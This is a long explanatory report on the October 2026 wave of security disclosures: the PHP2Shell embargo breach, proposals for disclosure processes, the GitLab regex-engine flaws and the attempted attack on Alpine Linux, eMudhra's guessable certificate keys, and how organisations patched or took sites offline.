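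The two men also disagree about who knew. Lorenc says he immediately notified the group, though by his own account he had already made his decision. Adermann says Lorenc acted "without any communication with the PHP team". Barnes points out that neither says exactly who heard from Chainguard, or when. Both statements could be true if Lorenc told other companies but not the maintainers.

Overall, the foundation has the better case. If the evidence was strong enough to end the embargo, it was an argument for a general release, which was for the maintainers to order. They also knew how far along the distributors were. There is no public evidence that Chainguard's builds led to a break-in during those six hours, and the security team knew of no working exploit when the official release came out. That does not make the decision a good one, because Lorenc could not have known how it would turn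 out.

### Can an embargo last two months?

The PHP embargo held for 70 days, from 11 August to 20 October. Embargoes fail when someone who knows about the flaw reveals it or an outsider finds it independently. A leak becomes more likely mainly as more people learn of the flaw, and rediscovery mainly as time passes.

If each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking information, the chance that none of them would leak is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The 1% is invented, and real organisations differ a great deal, but a group of this size is likely to leak even if nearly every member is careful.

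AI mostly affects the risk of rediscovery. Open-source developers were already arguing about this in April on oss-sec, a mailing list on open-source security. Willy Tarreau wrote that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Allard (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that embargoes had always been a very poor idea. In the same thread, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability handling for several large projects, wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports, even though they already limited embargoes to 90 days.

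The PHP case partly supports these critics, because four teams found the same underlying problem between August and October. But earlier AI-assisted audits had missed it. Capable people seem quite likely to rediscover a flaw once they have a reason to search hard in the right place. Until then, it may stay hidden for quite a while.

This makes even a small leak more dangerous, because anyone with access to a good model can then tell where a search would be worth the money. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a related argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that because AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, embargoes protect less than they did, and projects need to patch and release faster.

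Speed would help, but dropping embargoes altogether has risks. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the security company Theori published an exploit called CopyFail before Linux distributions had patches ready. They discussed what had gone wrong on a podcast, *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), whose makers thought the case foreshadowed what open-source software was about to face. For PHP, publishing immediately in August would have been even worse, because no fix existed. The repair took most of the ten weeks, so the embargo could not have been much shorter.

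The period in which many outsiders know about a flaw is easier to shorten. Chainguard received the full details only on 17 October, five days before the target date, although the foundation's reference to weeks of work suggests that other companies knew for longer. A project could keep a flaw within a small group while it writes the fix, then give distributors a few days to package it. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but distributors with few staff might not be ready in time, leaving their users waiting for the fix.

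Projects also have to decide whether to warn the public that a fix is coming. In May, developers of wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, debated this in a chat that the Bytecode Alliance (2026) archived. One developer suggested replacing public advance notices with a private list open to anyone with a plausible production use. Such a list would keep attackers from learning when to start looking, at least for a while. But PHP's would be enormous, and after the leak the foundation had little to gain from silence.

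Distributors still mostly defend the system. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, which Red Hat published five days after the PHP release, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process built on people and trust, however fast AI is. Red Hat has an interest in keeping embargoes because it depends on early notice to protect its customers, but its customers share that interest. The PHP case suggests that a two-month embargo is still possible, though maintainers should plan from the first day for it to fail and have a usable fix, or at least a tested way to block attacks, well before the target date.

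### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI published a proposal for handling such cases on the day of the PHP release. It is meant for critical flaws that affect many products at once, and it grew out of the PHP response. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for variants of the flaw.
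2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. For example, a distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, or a security company might write firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA, the US national cyber director's office, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, and partners in other countries.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
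5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Whether an organisation learns of a flaw early depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which could range from a description of the traces an attack leaves in network logs to a working exploit. The group would revisit the timeline if attackers exploited the flaw, details leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled fix put users at greater risk.

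These rules would have helped with only some of what went wrong in October. Stricter limits on information might have stopped the forum user's contact from learning about the flaws, or at least made the conditions clearer. They would not have stopped Calif, which found the flaw and made the exploit itself, or Chainguard, because a distributor needs the fix to build a patched copy. The plan also lists "exploited in the wild" as a reason to revisit the timeline, but Lorenc and Adermann disagreed over whether that had happened. A group that uses the plan would benefit from agreeing beforehand on what counts as exploitation and who decides.

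Using models to attack the fix is a sensible addition, because a repair that must cover many places in the code can easily miss one. The third stage is more debatable. Governments can warn operators of essential services, but some also collect vulnerabilities for their own use, so telling several of them early carries a risk that telling a Linux distributor does not.

Scale may be the hardest problem. OpenAI said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expected similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". The PHP response occupied maintainers, AI companies, governments and nearly 100 vendors for weeks. Few people have the skills for this work, and they could not do it for many flaws at once. It helps that the plan covers only flaws that affect many products, but the number of those is presumably rising too.

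OpenAI presented the plan as a draft and asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure periods should be, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer receive security updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are allowed to manage but can no longer log in to. In the longer term, OpenAI imagines constant scanning of the whole internet that either alerts site owners or patches their systems directly.

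Automatic patching would close the gap between a fix's release and its installation, when most users are in danger. But the PHP team had hesitated for two years, partly because it feared breaking existing sites. A system that patched millions of servers without waiting for their owners could spread a bad fix as fast as a good one, and the owners would want to know who was liable.

### The PHP Foundation's reforms

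The foundation's own changes mainly address the stalled repair of 2024. The security team used to need consensus, but it has begun changing its procedures so that it can decide by majority, and it encourages compromises. According to the statement Greig quotes, a serious flaw whose repair involves hard trade-offs "would now reach the PHP Foundation leadership much sooner".

The PHP Foundation also created an Ecosystem Security Team in May 2026. It works with the PHP security team on sorting reports, coordinating with others and making PHP harder to attack. The foundation credits Dusch with much better communication between its staff and the security team. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help handle and fix reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to work on hardening. The team now tests reports with special builds of PHP that expose memory errors, and in environments that match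 every platform PHP supports.

Most of these changes were therefore under way before the leak, and several before Calif's report. This makes them more credible than promises made during a crisis, and it also means they were not a response to the events of 20 and 21 October. Faster decisions would not have kept the CVE identifiers off a forum or made Chainguard wait, but they would help indirectly, because a team that fixes a flaw sooner has to keep it secret for less time.

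Greig writes that the foundation listed dozens of changes that would prevent a similar situation, a stronger claim than the foundation's own statement about reaching the leadership sooner. Majority voting removes one cause of delay, but the team members who feared shipping the wrong fix in 2024 had good reasons. A majority can choose a repair that breaks other people's software, and can do so faster than a group that needs everyone to agree. The new procedure will work well only if the voters understand the engine, which few developers do.

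Those few did most of the work in October. Dusch credited three developers, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, who spent days and nights on PHP's underlying code while he handled communication. They had to fix every place where the same mistake occurred, since missing one would mean another release. The foundation pays them full time and says it could not otherwise have had several people working on the problem at once.

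That is also its argument for more money. Dusch asked companies that earn a lot from PHP to give back "just a tiny fraction" of it. But more funding would not quickly produce experts on PHP's engine, because new developers need time to learn it and the people best able to teach them are already busy with repairs.

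## The GitLab flaws and the month's other disclosures

GitLab stores source code and runs *pipelines*, the automated steps that test the code and build the finished program. The September and October flaws mattered most to organisations that run GitLab on their own servers ("self-managed" installations).

Control of such a server is usually more useful to an attacker than control of an ordinary website. The server tends to hold code along with the passwords and access keys that pipelines use to publish programs and reach other systems. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said in The Hacker News' *GitLab CVSS 10 File-Read Flaw Draws In-the-Wild Probes After Disclosure* (2026) that an intruder can also insert code into the pipelines and so reach "anything downstream of it". If the victim makes software, its customers could receive the attacker's code in a normal update.

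### Attacks in August and September

Arghire (2026), in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, reported that hackers had already begun exploiting a GitLab flaw in August, soon after it was disclosed. The flaw, CVE-2026-19478, let people without an account change or delete public projects and user data.

The next serious flaw, CVE-2026-85706, had a severity score of 10.0. Under certain conditions it let anyone read files on a GitLab server without logging in. It affected versions from 18.7 onward, and GitLab fixed it in September in versions 19.1.8, 19.2.6 and 19.3.2. watchTowr saw the first probes at 06:00 UTC on 11 September. The Hacker News reported that this was within hours of disclosure, while *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) puts the gap at one day. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the same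 day and gave federal agencies three days to update.

A flaw that only reveals files can be serious even without remote code execution, because the files on a GitLab server include settings that contain passwords and keys. Someone who has copied these may be able to log in later as a legitimate user, since installing the update does not invalidate stolen passwords or keys.

### Four flaws in one component

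Between 23 September and 21 October, GitLab repaired four flaws that could each have let an attacker run code on the server. The flaws were in Onigmo, the regular expression engine built into Ruby, a programming language GitLab relies on. A regular expression is a pattern for finding text, such as every date in a document, and Onigmo converts each pattern into a form the computer can run. GitLab users put these patterns in their pipeline settings, for example to choose which versions of the code a step applies to.

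One researcher, known as joaxcar, reported all four flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The two that GitLab fixed in September each scored 9.9, and an attacker needed a GitLab account to use them. GitLab's descriptions of the two October flaws, which each scored 10.0, do not include that requirement. Both October flaws are integer overflows, in which a calculation's result is too large for the space set aside for it and so comes out wrong.

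| Flaw | Fixed | Oldest affected version | Repaired versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-85706 (file reading) | September | 18.7 | 19.1.8, 19.2.6, 19.3.2 |
| CVE-2026-93577 and CVE-2026-89078 | 23 September | 19.2 | 19.2.7, 19.3.3, 19.4.1 |
| CVE-2026-97229 | 12 October | 19.2 | 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-110264 | 21 October | 7.0 | Seven versions, from 18.11.13 to 19.5.1 |

GitLab normally publishes security fixes on the second and fourth Wednesdays of the month but makes exceptions for high-severity flaws, according to its notes on an August release (GitLab, 2026). The first October release came on a Monday, two days before the next scheduled date, and the second came on the third Wednesday, so the company evidently thought that neither fix could wait for the next scheduled release.

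The second release also included fixes for four older series that GitLab's policy no longer covered. Even so, anyone still using a version between 7.0 and 18.10 had to upgrade to 18.11.13, which could be a big job on a server that nobody had updated for years. A single-server GitLab installation also stays offline until the update finishes converting the stored data.

GitLab did not say what conditions an attacker needed to exploit CVE-2026-110264, and it offered no temporary workaround. It did publish two rules to help administrators search their logs for attempted attacks. Withholding the conditions probably made attacks somewhat harder, but it also kept administrators from knowing whether their settings protected them, so they had to assume they were exposed and update.

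GitLab knew of no attacks using CVE-2026-110264 when it released the fix. The flaw was still not in CISA's catalogue on 29 October, according to *【緊急】GitLab CVE-2026-97229* (2026), a guide to the updates by the Japanese company FORSMILE. CISA added the other October flaw, CVE-2026-97229, that day. CISA did not say who had used it, when or how often, but one target had already published a detailed account.

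### The attack on Alpine Linux

Alpine Linux is a small Linux distribution that many developers use as a base for Docker images. The project builds its packages from a repository on its own GitLab server. An attacker who could change that repository unnoticed might reach a very large number of other systems.

Alpine Linux's *GitLab security incident* (2026) reports that the project updated its server on 13 October, a day after GitLab released its fix, but installed version 19.3.4 instead of the fixed version, 19.3.5. An attacker using a newly registered account started probing the server on 20 October and carried out the main attack the next day. Parts of GitLab crashed eight times, and in four of those cases the exploit had partly worked before it failed. The attacker had also downloaded Alpine's own GitLab image, presumably to adapt the exploit to that build.

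On 22 October the project installed GitLab 19.3.6, but the server remained vulnerable because GitLab had made the repair in the copy of Ruby that comes with its official packages, and Alpine's image used standard Ruby. The project discovered this four days later. Until then, anyone who checked only the GitLab version number would have thought the problem was fixed. The server was presumably also open to CVE-2026-110264, which is in the same engine.

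The project then closed the server to everyone except developers and build machines, rebuilt it from scratch, reset all passwords and replaced GitLab's secret keys. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports the project's warning that anyone else running GitLab with their own Ruby needs Ruby 3.3.13, 3.4.12, 4.0.9 or later, regardless of GitLab version.

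Alpine found no evidence that the attack succeeded, but could not rule it out. Failed attempts caused crashes, but a successful one would have left no crash and no trace in the web logs, so another attempt could have worked despite the eight crashes. Some logs from the day of the attack were gone, and neither the project nor its hosting company had recorded outgoing connections.

Other evidence suggests the attacker failed. Alpine found no unexpected files, keys or processes, and saw no private data going back to the attacker. The attacker also tried to get back in on 25 and 26 October, which someone with a hidden way in would have had less reason to do. These attempts are fairly weak evidence, because the update of 22 October or the blocking of the attacker's account a day later may have cut off access the attacker had before.

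The evidence about Alpine's packages is much better. The keys used to sign them have never been on the GitLab server. The project compared the changes made from 20 to 22 October with records the attacker could not reach, including a developer's copy of the repository and all 45 build machines, and found no tampering. It then began extending the checks to 27 October, when it closed the server. Even if the attacker took over the GitLab server, there is little sign that Alpine users received anything harmful.

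The incident was an exploitation attempt, as Alpine's own title describes it. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) uses the word "Exploited," which is stronger than the evidence supports.

Wider attempts followed. In *GitLab Server Takeover (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026), the security company CrowdSec counted 102 internet addresses that had sent matching requests between 4 and 9 November. The count does not show how many servers were taken over or how many attackers there were, since one person can use many addresses. CrowdSec considers the easiest targets to be servers that let anyone create an account, as Alpine's did.

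Attackers took longer to target this flaw than the earlier ones. They were probing for the September flaw within about a day, but the first known attempt to use CVE-2026-97229 came eight days after the fix, even though both flaws scored 10.0. A likely reason is that a file-reading flaw works in much the same way on every affected server, while an exploit that corrupts memory may need adjusting for each build. Eight days was still too short for Alpine, and earlier attempts by other attackers may have gone unnoticed.

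### Eleven days without a fix for Ruby

GitLab released its fix on 12 October, but Ruby's maintainers did not release theirs until 23 October. For those 11 days, anyone could examine GitLab's packages to see what had changed in Ruby, while people who used Ruby outside GitLab had no official fix to install. Alpine warned that any program that uses Ruby to process untrusted patterns is exposed. CISA also said that products other than GitLab might be affected, according to Security NEXT's *米当局、Ciscoセキュリティ製品と「GitLab」の脆弱性悪用に警鐘* (2026).

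The PHP Foundation had condemned Chainguard for publishing repaired builds about six hours early. Eleven days is far longer, though the cases differ because Chainguard broke an embargo it had joined. GitLab also had good reason to hurry because its own customers were in danger. But waiting for Ruby, or helping its maintainers release at the same time, would have protected people like Alpine's administrators, who installed GitLab's second October update within a day.

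### eMudhra's guessable keys

The certificates behind a browser's padlock come from companies called certificate authorities (MK, *Explained*, 2026), which sign them with private keys. Anyone who learns such a key can make certificates that look genuine.

On 20 October eMudhra (2026), an Indian certificate authority, published a statement about a security incident involving eight of the intermediate certificates it used to sign customers' certificates. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reported that it took less than a second to recover their private keys. A key of this type should be a random 384-bit number, which nobody could guess. Security researcher Scott Helme found that one of eMudhra's keys was the number 4, as reported in Greig (2026), *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security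 incident*.

Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, reports, citing an Indian government advisory, that six of the eight certificates were for websites and two were for signing programs. An attacker who had one of the website certificates and could intercept somebody's connection could impersonate any website and perhaps read or change the data exchanged. An attacker with one of the signing certificates could presumably make a malicious program look as if it came from a legitimate company.

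eMudhra blamed an error in a script, which had created weak keys alongside the proper ones, and said that it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). The company was not well placed to rule out misuse, though. Someone who had guessed a key could forge certificates on their own computer without ever connecting to eMudhra.

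Firefox, Apple and Chrome blocked the eight certificates, and eMudhra left the global website-certificate business. India's technology ministry described the effects on Indian sites as brief and limited. But Google also planned to stop trusting eMudhra's root certificate, on which its other certificates depend. EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) warned that some legitimate certificates would then stop working in Chrome unless their owners replaced them.

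Unlike browsers, much of the software that checks certificates does not update itself. *深度解读全球 72 小时安全风暴*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, noted on 22 October that common tools such as curl and Python still trusted the weak certificates by default. GitLab needed a further release, on 29 October, to stop trusting them.

eMudhra's weak certificates came from a mistake in how the company made its keys, which it evidently did not check properly before use. The widely used programs that check certificates were working as designed, and they accepted the weak ones because eMudhra was on their lists of trusted companies. The case therefore differs from the month's software flaws, although people often list them together.

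### Other disclosures of the same days

A flaw in code, a compromised package and a human mistake call for different responses. Users can normally fix a flaw by installing an update. When a package is compromised, an attacker has altered the copy that people download, so an update may have installed the malicious code. Users then have to remove it and change any passwords it could have read. The attack on AOMEI Backupper's update servers, which some accounts include in Black October, was of this second kind, and the attack on Alpine could have led to something similar.

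**Railway** runs other people's applications on its own servers, and Silcock's list of the week's incidents includes a bug there. A hosting company can usually repair its platform for all customers at once, as GitLab did with GitLab.com. Customers then mostly have to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before the repair.

**musl** is a C library, a collection of basic functions that programs need to run on Linux. Alpine Linux uses it throughout, so a bug in musl could affect many of the same systems as an attack on Alpine's packages. Some programs contain their own copy of musl, so updating the operating system's copy does not fix them, just as updating GitLab did not fix Alpine's Ruby.

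**LiteLLM** lets a program send requests to models from many AI companies through a single interface. It generally needs an access key for each company, and an attacker who obtained the keys could run up large bills or read data. The flaw affected AI software, but this doesn't show whether anyone used AI to find it.

**PingCAP** makes the database TiDB and sells a hosted version of it. 雷峰网 reported that attackers claimed to have taken 10.6 terabytes of data from the hosted service, including customers' access keys and code repository information. This was an alleged theft, not the disclosure of a flaw, and attackers have reason to exaggerate such claims, particularly if they want to sell the data or demand a ransom.

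Somebody made a set of **Linux** vulnerabilities public by accidentally posting them in the wrong group chat. The PHP identifiers also became public through a person's mistake. No embargo rule can fully prevent such mistakes, because people who are allowed to know about a flaw have to discuss it somewhere.

Administrators also had routine updates to install. The Node.js project fixed more than ten vulnerabilities on 21 October, four of them rated high, and the web server nginx had received five fixes a week earlier. An administrator who used PHP, GitLab and Node.js could have had to update all three on the same day.

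### How much of the month was an AI story?

The better-documented cases differ a great deal in what is known about AI's part.

| Software or service | Made public | Severity | Who found it | AI's part | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2026-85706 | September | 10.0 | Not named by The Hacker News | None described | Yes, from 11 September |
| GitLab, CVE-2026-97229 | 12 October | 10.0 | joaxcar | Asserted by 雷峰网 without a source | Yes, attempts from 20 October |
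| PHP2Shell (two flaws) | 20–21 October | 9.2 each | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | Documented by the finders | Yes |
| GitLab, CVE-2026-110264 | 21 October | 10.0 | joaxcar | Asserted by 雷峰网 without a source | None known in late October |
| eMudhra | 20 October | Forged certificates for any website | Researchers, including Scott Helme | None described | No evidence of misuse, says eMudhra |
| PingCAP | By 22 October | 10.6 terabytes, by the attackers' claim | Attackers announced it | None described | Alleged theft |

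PHP2Shell is the only one of these cases where the finders have explained how they used AI models. It was also by far the best-known disclosure of the month, which is probably part of the reason people attribute the whole cluster to AI.

It is unclear whether AI helped find the four GitLab flaws. 雷峰网 writes, without giving a source, that a researcher used AI to find four flaws in the same engine within a month, much faster than people usually manage alone. The same article says the PHP flaws are 22 years old, for which there is little good evidence, so its unsupported statements deserve some caution. The Hacker News credits joaxcar with all four GitLab flaws and does not mention AI.

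Four similar flaws in 28 days could be the work of somebody with a good model, or of a skilled person who has found a neglected component and keeps looking there. Both explanations could be true. A researcher learns from the first discovery how the code goes wrong, which makes the next flaws easier to find, and GitLab's bug bounty programme pays people to continue. The fourth flaw had been in the code since 2014, which mostly shows that few people had searched it carefully enough.

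A lack of documentation is only weak evidence that AI was not involved. Researchers do not have to name their tools, and by October 2026 they commonly used models to read unfamiliar code. It would be surprising if AI had contributed only to PHP2Shell. But the eMudhra flaw could have been found without AI, since anyone who tried small numbers could discover a private key with the value four.

AI also did not cause the mistakes that made some of these incidents worse. One person chose the wrong GitLab version at Alpine, and another posted in the wrong chat. AI may have made such mistakes more harmful by shortening the time before someone exploits them. This is plausible for Alpine's attacker, who was adapting an exploit to one particular build about a week after the fix, but Alpine reports no evidence of how the attacker worked.

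### What the CVE counts can show

The month's best-known flaws were a small fraction of the vulnerabilities reported. The CVE catalogue gained roughly 48,000 entries in 2025, or about 4,000 a month. GitLab fixed 35 vulnerabilities in its two October releases, 24 in the first, as Smith reported, and 11 in the second. Only two were critical, and all 35 equal less than 1% of an average month's entries in 2025.

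The total for 2026 will probably be much higher than the 48,000 entries of 2025. One of the lesser flaws that GitLab fixed on 21 October is numbered CVE-2026-112212, so the year's numbering had already passed 112,000. Organisations reserve the numbers in blocks and leave some unused, so this figure is not a count of published vulnerabilities, and comparing it directly with the 2025 total would greatly exaggerate the growth.

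More entries do not necessarily mean more danger, because a new entry usually describes a flaw that already existed. CVE-2026-110264 had been in GitLab for 12 years before it was disclosed. Customers who installed the update became safer, while those who did not were in more danger because attackers now knew that the flaw existed. The effect of a disclosure therefore depends heavily on how quickly people install the fix, which the number of entries does not measure.

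Most entries are also much less serious than the ones that make the news. In November GitLab fixed 37 vulnerabilities in one release, more than in both October releases together. *GitLab fixes 37 vulnerabilities*, a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET, rated four of them high and described the most severe, none of which was close to 10.0. November's release was clearly the least urgent of the three, despite having the highest count.

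Counting practices also make the totals less reliable. PHP2Shell has two identifiers for what Wiz describes as four exploitable bugs. The eMudhra incident led to an identifier, CVE-2026-111943, for software that trusted the weak certificates, even though the original error was a company's badly made keys. Large products can add many entries at once because their makers search hard for flaws. In late October, Security NEXT ran headlines about 167 vulnerabilities fixed in a new version of Firefox and nearly 300 in macOS, and those figures at least partly reflect thorough searching.

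The volume of updates does create one danger, because somebody has to decide which ones matter. GitLab's self-managed customers had at least five security releases to install in the seven weeks to 29 October. In August GitLab had urged all of these customers to upgrade "immediately" to a routine scheduled release, so the same advice in October could easily have seemed routine. Alpine's administrators acted on it within a day, but they picked the wrong version from several with similar numbers.

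## Patching: who could update, who went offline and who was left exposed

After the PHP project released patched versions on 21 October, each website's safety depended mostly on how soon someone installed one. Updates take longer to install for PHP than for a web browser, a difference Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation discussed in his interview with Barnes. A browser's maker can send an update straight to users' computers, but a PHP update usually goes through a distributor and often a hosting company too, and either can delay it.

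### From the PHP project to a working website

Distributors such as Debian and Ubuntu had a head start because they received the patch during the embargo. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) noted on 21 October that Ubuntu had just released its updated packages.

Small website owners typically rent space from a hosting company, which installs PHP updates for all its customers. One update can protect thousands of sites, but it can also break some of them, so a careful host tests it first. Meanwhile, customers can do little except wait or take their sites offline.

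An organisation with its own servers has to install the updated package and then restart PHP, because a running program keeps using the old code. If it uses Docker, it has to get a patched base image, rebuild its own image from it, and replace every running container. Many large organisations also require tests and approval before anyone changes an important system.

Some products, including hosting control panels and certain devices, have PHP built in. Their owners generally cannot replace it themselves and need an update from the maker. On 21 October, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told users to keep watching for such updates, since vendors might publish them later than PHP published its own.

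InfoQ reported that many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired package, and how to tell that it had arrived. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the Swedish security company Detectify, said that organisations that knew where all their PHP was running faced "an afternoon of updates". For others, the danger was in forgotten systems, such as an old marketing site.

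Even after an update, the version number doesn't always show whether a server is safe. The PHP project released fixes in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. Linux distributors, however, often add a security fix to the older version they already supply without changing the version number, so a safe server can look out of date. The opposite happened with GitLab on Alpine Linux, where a server with the right version number was still vulnerable.

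### The patch gap

The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation. Attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw, and AI models have made this faster, so a site that has not updated may be in more danger just after a release than just before it.

Jardim said before the release that attackers were already listing servers that reported running PHP, sorted by version, so they would be ready to act once they could study the fix. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), which reports these remarks, also states that most attackers can now use AI to create a working exploit in under an hour.

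The article gives no measurement for this, and as far as anyone can tell, it was much too short for PHP2Shell. Jake Knott of watchTowr said on 21 October that attackers were already using tools they had written with AI, but that none had succeeded. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by Sunday 25 October. That was four days after the release, and they could study both the fix and Calif's leaked video.

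Some attackers may have needed less than four days, since those who succeed have no reason to announce it. The first known attempts to exploit two of the GitLab flaws came about one day and eight days after disclosure.

Even four days was too short for most PHP users. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 42 million publicly reachable PHP services, of which more than 10 million had the fix by 27 October. After six days, about three quarters were without a confirmed fix. At the same pace, updating the rest would have taken until mid-November. The real pace was probably slower, because the most attentive operators update first and many of the others run versions for which PHP offers no fix.

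Web application firewalls gave some sites protection in the meantime. Cloudflare switched on its rules at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, almost 11 hours before the scheduled release, according to Krebs on Security. Such rules can protect a site whatever version of PHP it runs, but they work by recognising malicious requests, which attackers can disguise. CISA said only that firewalls might provide some protection for a time.

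### What governments advised

European agencies began telling people to prepare before a fix existed. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from the team that helps protect the EU institutions' computer systems, has a release time of 20:33 on 20 October. Its only references were PHP's own notice and two social media posts, one of them by the researcher Kevin Beaumont. It advised organisations to find their PHP applications and prepare to patch them, and to consider cutting internet-facing applications off from public networks if they could not patch immediately.

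The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in *Critical security issue affecting PHP*. It told organisations to identify systems running any version of PHP, starting with those exposed to the internet, and to monitor them for malicious activity. Where a quick repair was not feasible, it said organisations "should consider taking the system offline".

On the day of the release, CISA urged organisations to install the new versions immediately (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). It later told them to inventory all systems running PHP, apply the patch, and take offline any they could not update immediately.

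The NSA went a little further than the two European agencies, recommending that systems be disconnected if they could not be updated immediately. It also advised organisations to keep more detailed logs and to replace *end-of-life versions* of PHP, which the project no longer repairs. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* that the FBI joined the warning to update or go offline. Germany, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands published warnings too.

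The agencies agreed on what to do, and most of their advice was sensible whatever the attackers were doing. The advice to disconnect was harder to follow. A hobby site loses little by closing for a day, but closing a public service causes certain harm to avoid possible harm. Neither the NSA nor CERT-EU explained how an operator should weigh those harms.

### Who went offline

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig. Many did so before the fix came out.

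Online communities were among the first. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of sites that had closed or restricted access by then:

- 4chan, an anonymous message board, went read-only while it waited for the update.
- Something Awful closed its forums.
- The bookmarking service Pinboard, the art site Fur Affinity, the game publisher Choice of Games and the explain xkcd wiki all went offline.
- DeviantArt was down "for maintenance" and had not said why.

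Read-only mode keeps old posts available and stops visitors from submitting new ones. It protects a site less if the server still uses PHP to build each page, because the vulnerable code keeps running.

The Internet Archive went offline briefly. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, wrote that staff saw attacks soon after the announcement. The site ran older versions of PHP, so staff used Anthropic's Claude to write fixes for them. They then simulated attacks using AI models running on their own machines, strengthened the firewall and deployed the repaired versions overnight.

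AI therefore shortened the patch gap here by helping defenders write a fix that the PHP project did not offer. Few small sites could do the same, because writing a fix for old PHP code takes someone who can judge whether it works, and PHP's own maintainers had struggled with this one for two years. The Archive could presumably start from the official patch or from what others had published about it, which would have made the job much easier.

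Irei names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*, a short summary of a BBC report, says that the foundation withdrew some of its systems, Finland shut its public government web services and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its website. Greig points to a notice from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways.

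The UK government took 32 websites offline. On 22 October, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there were "no indications" of an intrusion, according to BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code*, which summarises a Guardian report. Greig reported that Nintendo and the Charité hospital in Berlin also took services offline.

Some headlines didn't clearly distinguish closed sites from hacked ones. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* offered a list of the major websites "affected so far, from Wikipedia to the Internet Archive". Both had closed or restricted services as a precaution, and neither is known to have lost control of a server. Other sites presumably showed error pages for a few minutes because their owners were installing the update.

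With hindsight, many closures on 20 and 21 October probably prevented no attacks, since the PHP security team knew of no working public exploit when the fix came out. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that by 27 October the security profession was under increased scrutiny because the attacks it had warned of were slow to appear. But operators had to decide whether to go offline without knowing that attacks would be slow to appear. Calif's exploit worked, a video of it was circulating, and Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October. For a forum or an archive, a day offline was a reasonable precaution. It was a less obvious choice for a hospital or a government service, though these also had more to lose from a break-in.

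### How many servers were exposed

Nobody knows how many servers an attacker could have taken over. The published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Websites that use PHP | Wiz, among others |
| 42 million | PHP services reachable from the internet, by Censys's count | Greig |
| 5.1 million | Internet addresses that VirusTotal identified as running PHP | Greig |
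| At least 758,000 | Those of the 5.1 million that showed an end-of-life version | Greig |
| 85,000 | Those of the 5.1 million on the newest versions before the fix | Greig |
| About 50% | Vulnerable systems that may not receive a patch, as estimated by Cisco Talos | Greig |

The 70% figure had the most influence on public alarm. Krebs on Security used it for the share of websites that needed to update, which is roughly fair. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as writing that 70% of "the Internet" was affected, which is a broader claim because the internet includes much more than websites.

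The PHP project warned in its advisory that every installation serving web requests was at risk. It considered the risk highest for mod_php, which runs PHP inside the Apache web server, because researchers had demonstrated an exploit there. News Wire's *PHP2Shell flaw, NCSC urges New Zealand websites to patch now* (2026) quotes this part of the advisory. The NSA did not make this distinction and stated that servers running affected versions "are exploitable". Its simpler wording was useful for getting people to update, but it is a poor basis for counting potential victims.

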